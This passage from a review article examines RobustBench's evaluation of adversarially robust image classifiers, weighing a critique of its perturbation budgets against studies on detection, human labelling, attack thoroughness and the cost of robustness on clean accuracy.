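With a limit of 8/255 per value, the maximum L2 norm of the perturbation is 1.74 for a 32×32 RGB image, 3.48 at 64×64 and 6.96 at 128×128. The detector also has 16 times as many altered values to examine at 128×128 as at 32×32, so it isn't surprising that detection improves with resolution.

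But the extra pixels also help an attacker, because many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the network's output. On the CelebA-HQ portraits at ε = 0.5/255, Lorenz and colleagues found that AutoAttack's success rate rose from 10.91% at 32 pixels to 28.14% at 64 and 61.98% at 128. An attacker can therefore often use a smaller ε on larger images.

Halving ε each time the resolution doubles keeps the largest ℓ2 change the same. Lorenz and colleagues tested enough budgets to compare resolutions on this basis. The table shows their ASRD figures for AutoAttack and the black-box random forest, rearranged for this comparison.

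| Largest ℓ2 change | ε at 32, 64 and 128 px | ImageNet, ASRD at 32, 64 and 128 px | CelebA-HQ, ASRD at 32, 64 and 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 8/255, 4/255, 2/255 | 11.00%, 19.33%, 41.00% | 21.67%, 40.00%, 53.67% |
| 0.87 | 4/255, 2/255, 1/255 | 27.32%, 40.00%, 47.33% | 37.46%, 45.68%, 53.25% |
| 0.43 | 2/255, 1/255, 0.5/255 | 45.67%, 54.64%, 44.31% | 34.59%, 34.27%, 33.26% |

The trend reverses in the upper two rows, where AutoAttack evades the detector more often as the images get larger. Its success rate against the classifier stays above 98% there, so the increase comes almost entirely from worse detection. The bottom row shows no clear trend. The white-box random forest also missed more on larger ImageNet images in the 0.87 and 0.43 rows, though its ASRD never exceeded 14%. The smallest budget is close to a practical limit because saving an image in the usual format rounds away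 changes smaller than half a step, as Lorenz and colleagues point out.

Equal ℓ2 size isn't the only sensible basis for comparison, and RobustBench fixes ε for each dataset. But an attacker can lower ε on larger images, and the black-box detector then does no better on them than on small ones. The critique's broader claim, that CIFAR-10 results can't be carried over to larger images, is better supported. The best evidence for it is that the attack's success rate at ε = 0.5/255 rises with image size, which doesn't depend on detection. This evidence covers only undefended networks, and Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate one for each image size.

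In *GreedyPixel*, Wang and colleagues asked thirty people to judge whether attacked images were indistinguishable from the originals. The participants found changes to CIFAR-10 images easier to detect than changes to ImageNet images, which appears to contradict the critique on resolution. For AutoAttack at 4/255, however, they saw no difference in 32 of 50 CIFAR-10 images and 38 of 50 ImageNet images, a gap small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues ran MagNet, their automatic detector, only on CIFAR-10, so they have no evidence on how resolution affects detection by machine. Their study does bear on the claim about human observers that Lorenz and colleagues later dropped from their abstract, because people failed to notice most of AutoAttack's changes at half the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

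## Whether the budget and the attacker are realistic

Lorenz and colleagues call AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 "unrealistically strong". They could mean that the perturbation changes what an image shows, or that no real attacker would work this way. Detection tests can't establish either claim. AutoAttack may also be too weak, if it fails to find perturbations that would fool a model, and a benchmark can have all of these faults at once.

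### Whether attacked images still fit their labels

RobustBench marks a model wrong whenever its answer differs from the original label, which is fair only if the label still fits the image after the attack. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't, but they didn't test this. The best evidence comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who built the CIFAR-10 model that led the leaderboard in April 2026 with 73.71% robust accuracy.

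They first asked how far larger models and more data could raise that score. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results with a formula for the model's loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are fitted constants, and B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains. The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 top-end chips.

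To find out why some errors might be unavoidable, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The three researchers also rated their confidence as high or low, and later labelled the originals. On average, they were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a convincing picture of that class. The others showed no clear object.

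If people correctly labeled all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273).

These figures are rough. Three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative sample, and 90.46% is an upper estimate, because people would probably get some of the 7,371 images wrong. The count of 727 may include images that were unclear from the start. The model misclassified 632 test images before any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged. If Bartoldson and colleagues followed that procedure, nearly a quarter of the images they showed people were unperturbed.

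Even so, the study gives good reason to think that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, and that a perfect score is out of reach. But the invalid images account for only 28% of the model's errors. In the other 1,902 cases the original label still fitted, so these still count as errors.

The study also doesn't confirm what Lorenz and colleagues suggested about their own images, because Lorenz and colleagues attacked undefended networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people more easily, while those computed on undefended networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. The same budget can therefore make a horse look like a deer if the attack targets a robust model, but leave it recognisable if the target is undefended. AutoAttack also computes new perturbations for each model, so the 727 images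 that were invalid for one model may be valid for another. Removing invalid images from the leaderboard's tests would require a new human check for each entry, or a smaller ε.

Whether an attacked image's original label is still correct doesn't depend on whether a detector flags the image. If an attack has turned a horse into a convincing deer, "horse" is wrong even if no detector flags it, and a detector may flag an image that still obviously shows a horse. Discounting detectable attacks, as Lorenz and colleagues do, would therefore remove images whose labels are no longer correct only by chance.

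### Whether real attackers work this way

One argument for treating resistance to small perturbations as a minimum requirement is that an attacker who can make large changes to an image can usually make small ones too. Giving an attacker more options can only lower a model's accuracy, so a model that fails at 8/255 also fails against an equally well-informed attacker with more freedom. By this argument, a high score is necessary but not sufficient for security.

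Critics reply that the rules are too far from practice for the score to mean much. Gilmer and colleagues argued for more realistic threat models in *Motivating the Rules of the Game* (2018), as did Apruzzese and colleagues in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). For example, someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter needs viewers to see the content but doesn't need to hide the alteration. They can crop the picture, mirror it or add a border. They probably don't have the filter's weights either, so they would try different changes until one worked.

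A limit on visible change makes more sense when a person will also look at the image and must not notice anything wrong. The white-box assumption is also defensible, because keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection. Perturbations computed on an older, related model lowered one RobustBench entry's score by seven points.

RobustBench's attacker knows far more than the person trying to beat the filter but is allowed to do far less. Calling this attacker "unrealistically strong" describes only its knowledge. Models look much worse when the limits on what it can do are removed. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes an experiment in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack.

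In their documentation, Croce and colleagues defend small-perturbation robustness as useful for security, but also for transfer learning (adapting a trained network to a new task), interpretability and resisting unfamiliar perturbations. They include a counterexample to the last of these uses. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, a normally trained model classified 74.4% correctly, while three models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training does help on average across all the corruption types in that test set.

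In *Beyond Accuracy*, a much larger comparison, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet models and also found mixed effects. Adversarially trained models handled unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches, better and relied more on shape and less on texture. But they were less accurate on ordinary images, and their accuracy varied more from class to class.

The most striking evidence that AutoAttack scores reflect more than resistance to one set of attacks comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample them, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured how varied the samples were, using

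(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. The result is 1 if the images differ in only one way, and 3,072 if they vary equally in every way that a CIFAR-10 image can.

Real photographs of one class scored about 10. The figure for an undefended network was about 3,060, so it confidently classified almost every kind of noise as a cat. Across 18 networks, the figure fell as robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust. A few of the samples from those networks looked like dogs, horses or deer, but samples from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy still looked like noise.

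Part of this trend may come from the 90% threshold. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence even to test images they classify correctly, so the threshold is stricter for them. Salvatore and colleagues also didn't test whether a change of 8/255 alters an image's correct label. But their results weaken the claim that the leaderboard measures only resistance to an artificial attack.

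### The cost of robustness on ordinary images

How realistic the attacker is matters to anyone choosing a model, because making a model robust lowers its accuracy on clean images. RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, but not what a normally trained model would achieve. Bunzel compared 186 models with normally trained ones and found an average drop of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the ranking.

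These averages allow an estimate of how common attacks must be before a robust model makes fewer mistakes overall. Suppose that a share q of images is attacked, that an undefended model gets all of those wrong, and that the robust model has robust accuracy r but loses g points on clean images. The robust model comes out ahead when

q > g / (g + r)

The table applies this to Bunzel's averages.

| Ranking | Clean accuracy lost (g) | Robust accuracy (r) | Attacked share needed |
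|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 3.50 points | 76.36% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 7.59 points | 53.44% | 12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 8.52 points | 46.69% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 17.47 points | 32.12% | 35% |

Few systems face fully informed attackers that often. An error on an attacked image may do more harm than an ordinary error, but if one image in 1,000 were attacked, it would have to do about 140 times as much harm to justify using the average robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ ranking.

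The trade-off is better for the best models. The model by Bartoldson and colleagues classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, only 1.1 points below the undefended network at the bottom of the leaderboard. It would be more accurate overall than that network once about 1.5% of images were attacked. Compared with the best normally trained model that Bunzel found, which scored 99.50%, that share rises to about 7%. Bunzel's averages are approximate too, because about half of the comparisons use a related design instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

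This gives some support to the worry that RobustBench holds back useful methods. A defence that stops only crude attacks but barely reduces clean accuracy could be the better choice for many systems, yet it would rank near the bottom of the leaderboard.

### Whether AutoAttack searches well enough

Researchers have separately studied how well attacks find the perturbations that exist. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, seven of them defended. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image.

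They scored an attack by how close it came to the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found. For each attack, they plotted the model's robust accuracy against ε. A better attack pushes this curve down sooner and leaves less area beneath it. They also drew a curve for an ideal attack, which takes the best result on each image. With a for the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ for the budget at which the ideal attack breaks every image, the score is

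(a · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a · ε₀ − area under the ideal curve)

An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest known perturbation, and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀.

APGD, the main component of AutoAttack, doesn't normally search for small perturbations, so Cinà and colleagues ran it at a series of budgets and kept the smallest that worked for each image. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, its two versions scored 97.6% and 97.5%, higher than every minimum-norm attack. DeepFool, as implemented in the Foolbox library, scored 46.8%, one of the worst results.

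Lorenz and colleagues also took their DeepFool from Foolbox. The low score is an average over mostly defended models, so the attack may have worked better on their undefended network. Still, testing their detector on APGD images from this kind of search would be a fairer comparison than testing it at five fixed budgets, as they did.

*AttackBench* also supports using several attacks in sequence. No single attack reached 100%. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original APGD scored only 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 97% with the logit-ratio loss. AutoAttack runs APGD with both losses. But the benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't score AutoAttack as a whole.

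Differences between implementations of the same attack are a reason to have a shared standard. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that a model can appear robust because it was tested with a poor implementation of a good attack. Under another norm, APGD scored 90.9% in one library but 26% in another, whose version restarted the search five times and so used up its allowance of passes. RobustBench avoids this problem by running the same code on every model.

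An attack can perform well on average and still fail on particular defences. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, though that count doesn't distinguish narrow wins from large ones. Talluri also discusses diffusion-based purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each input before classifying it. Its reported robustness disappeared when Kassis and colleagues computed its gradients correctly and allowed for its randomness. RobustBench's ban on random defences excludes most methods of this kind, so the case supports the ban more than it undermines AutoAttack's results on admitted models. Entries such as MeanSparse, whose scores fell when evaluators tried other attacks, provide better evidence about those models.

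A benchmark can thus allow unrealistically large changes and still miss some that fool the model. The budget sets which changes are allowed, and the search determines how many of the successful ones the attack finds. Suppose a model withstands every change up to 4/255 on 70 of 100 images, but every change up to 8/255 on only 50. If the attack at 8/255 misses five of the 50 failures, the score is 55. That overstates robustness at 8/255 and understates it for someone who thinks 4/255 is the realistic limit. A smaller ε wouldn't make the search more thorough, and a better search would find more invalid images as well as more real failures.

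### How researchers received the critique

Croce and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Lorenz and colleagues. When Bunzel examined the leaderboard in 2026, its budgets had not changed and its newest model was from 2024.

The critique had some influence on *Beyond Accuracy*. Hesse and colleagues cite it in an appendix on their choice of attacks, and measured robustness with FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack. Their measure is the geometric mean of a model's accuracy under the two attacks, divided by its accuracy on clean images. They compared this measure with AutoAttack and found that the two led to very similar conclusions.

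This choice doesn't address the critique's main complaint. FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, and at 8/255 the detector had caught their images about as easily as AutoAttack's. To address the complaint, a measure would need to use minimum-norm attacks or include a detector. The similar conclusions suggest that the choice of fixed-budget attack matters little when comparing broad groups of models, such as those with and without adversarial training. But a weaker attack can miss enough adversarial examples to change the order of robust models that are only a point or two apart.
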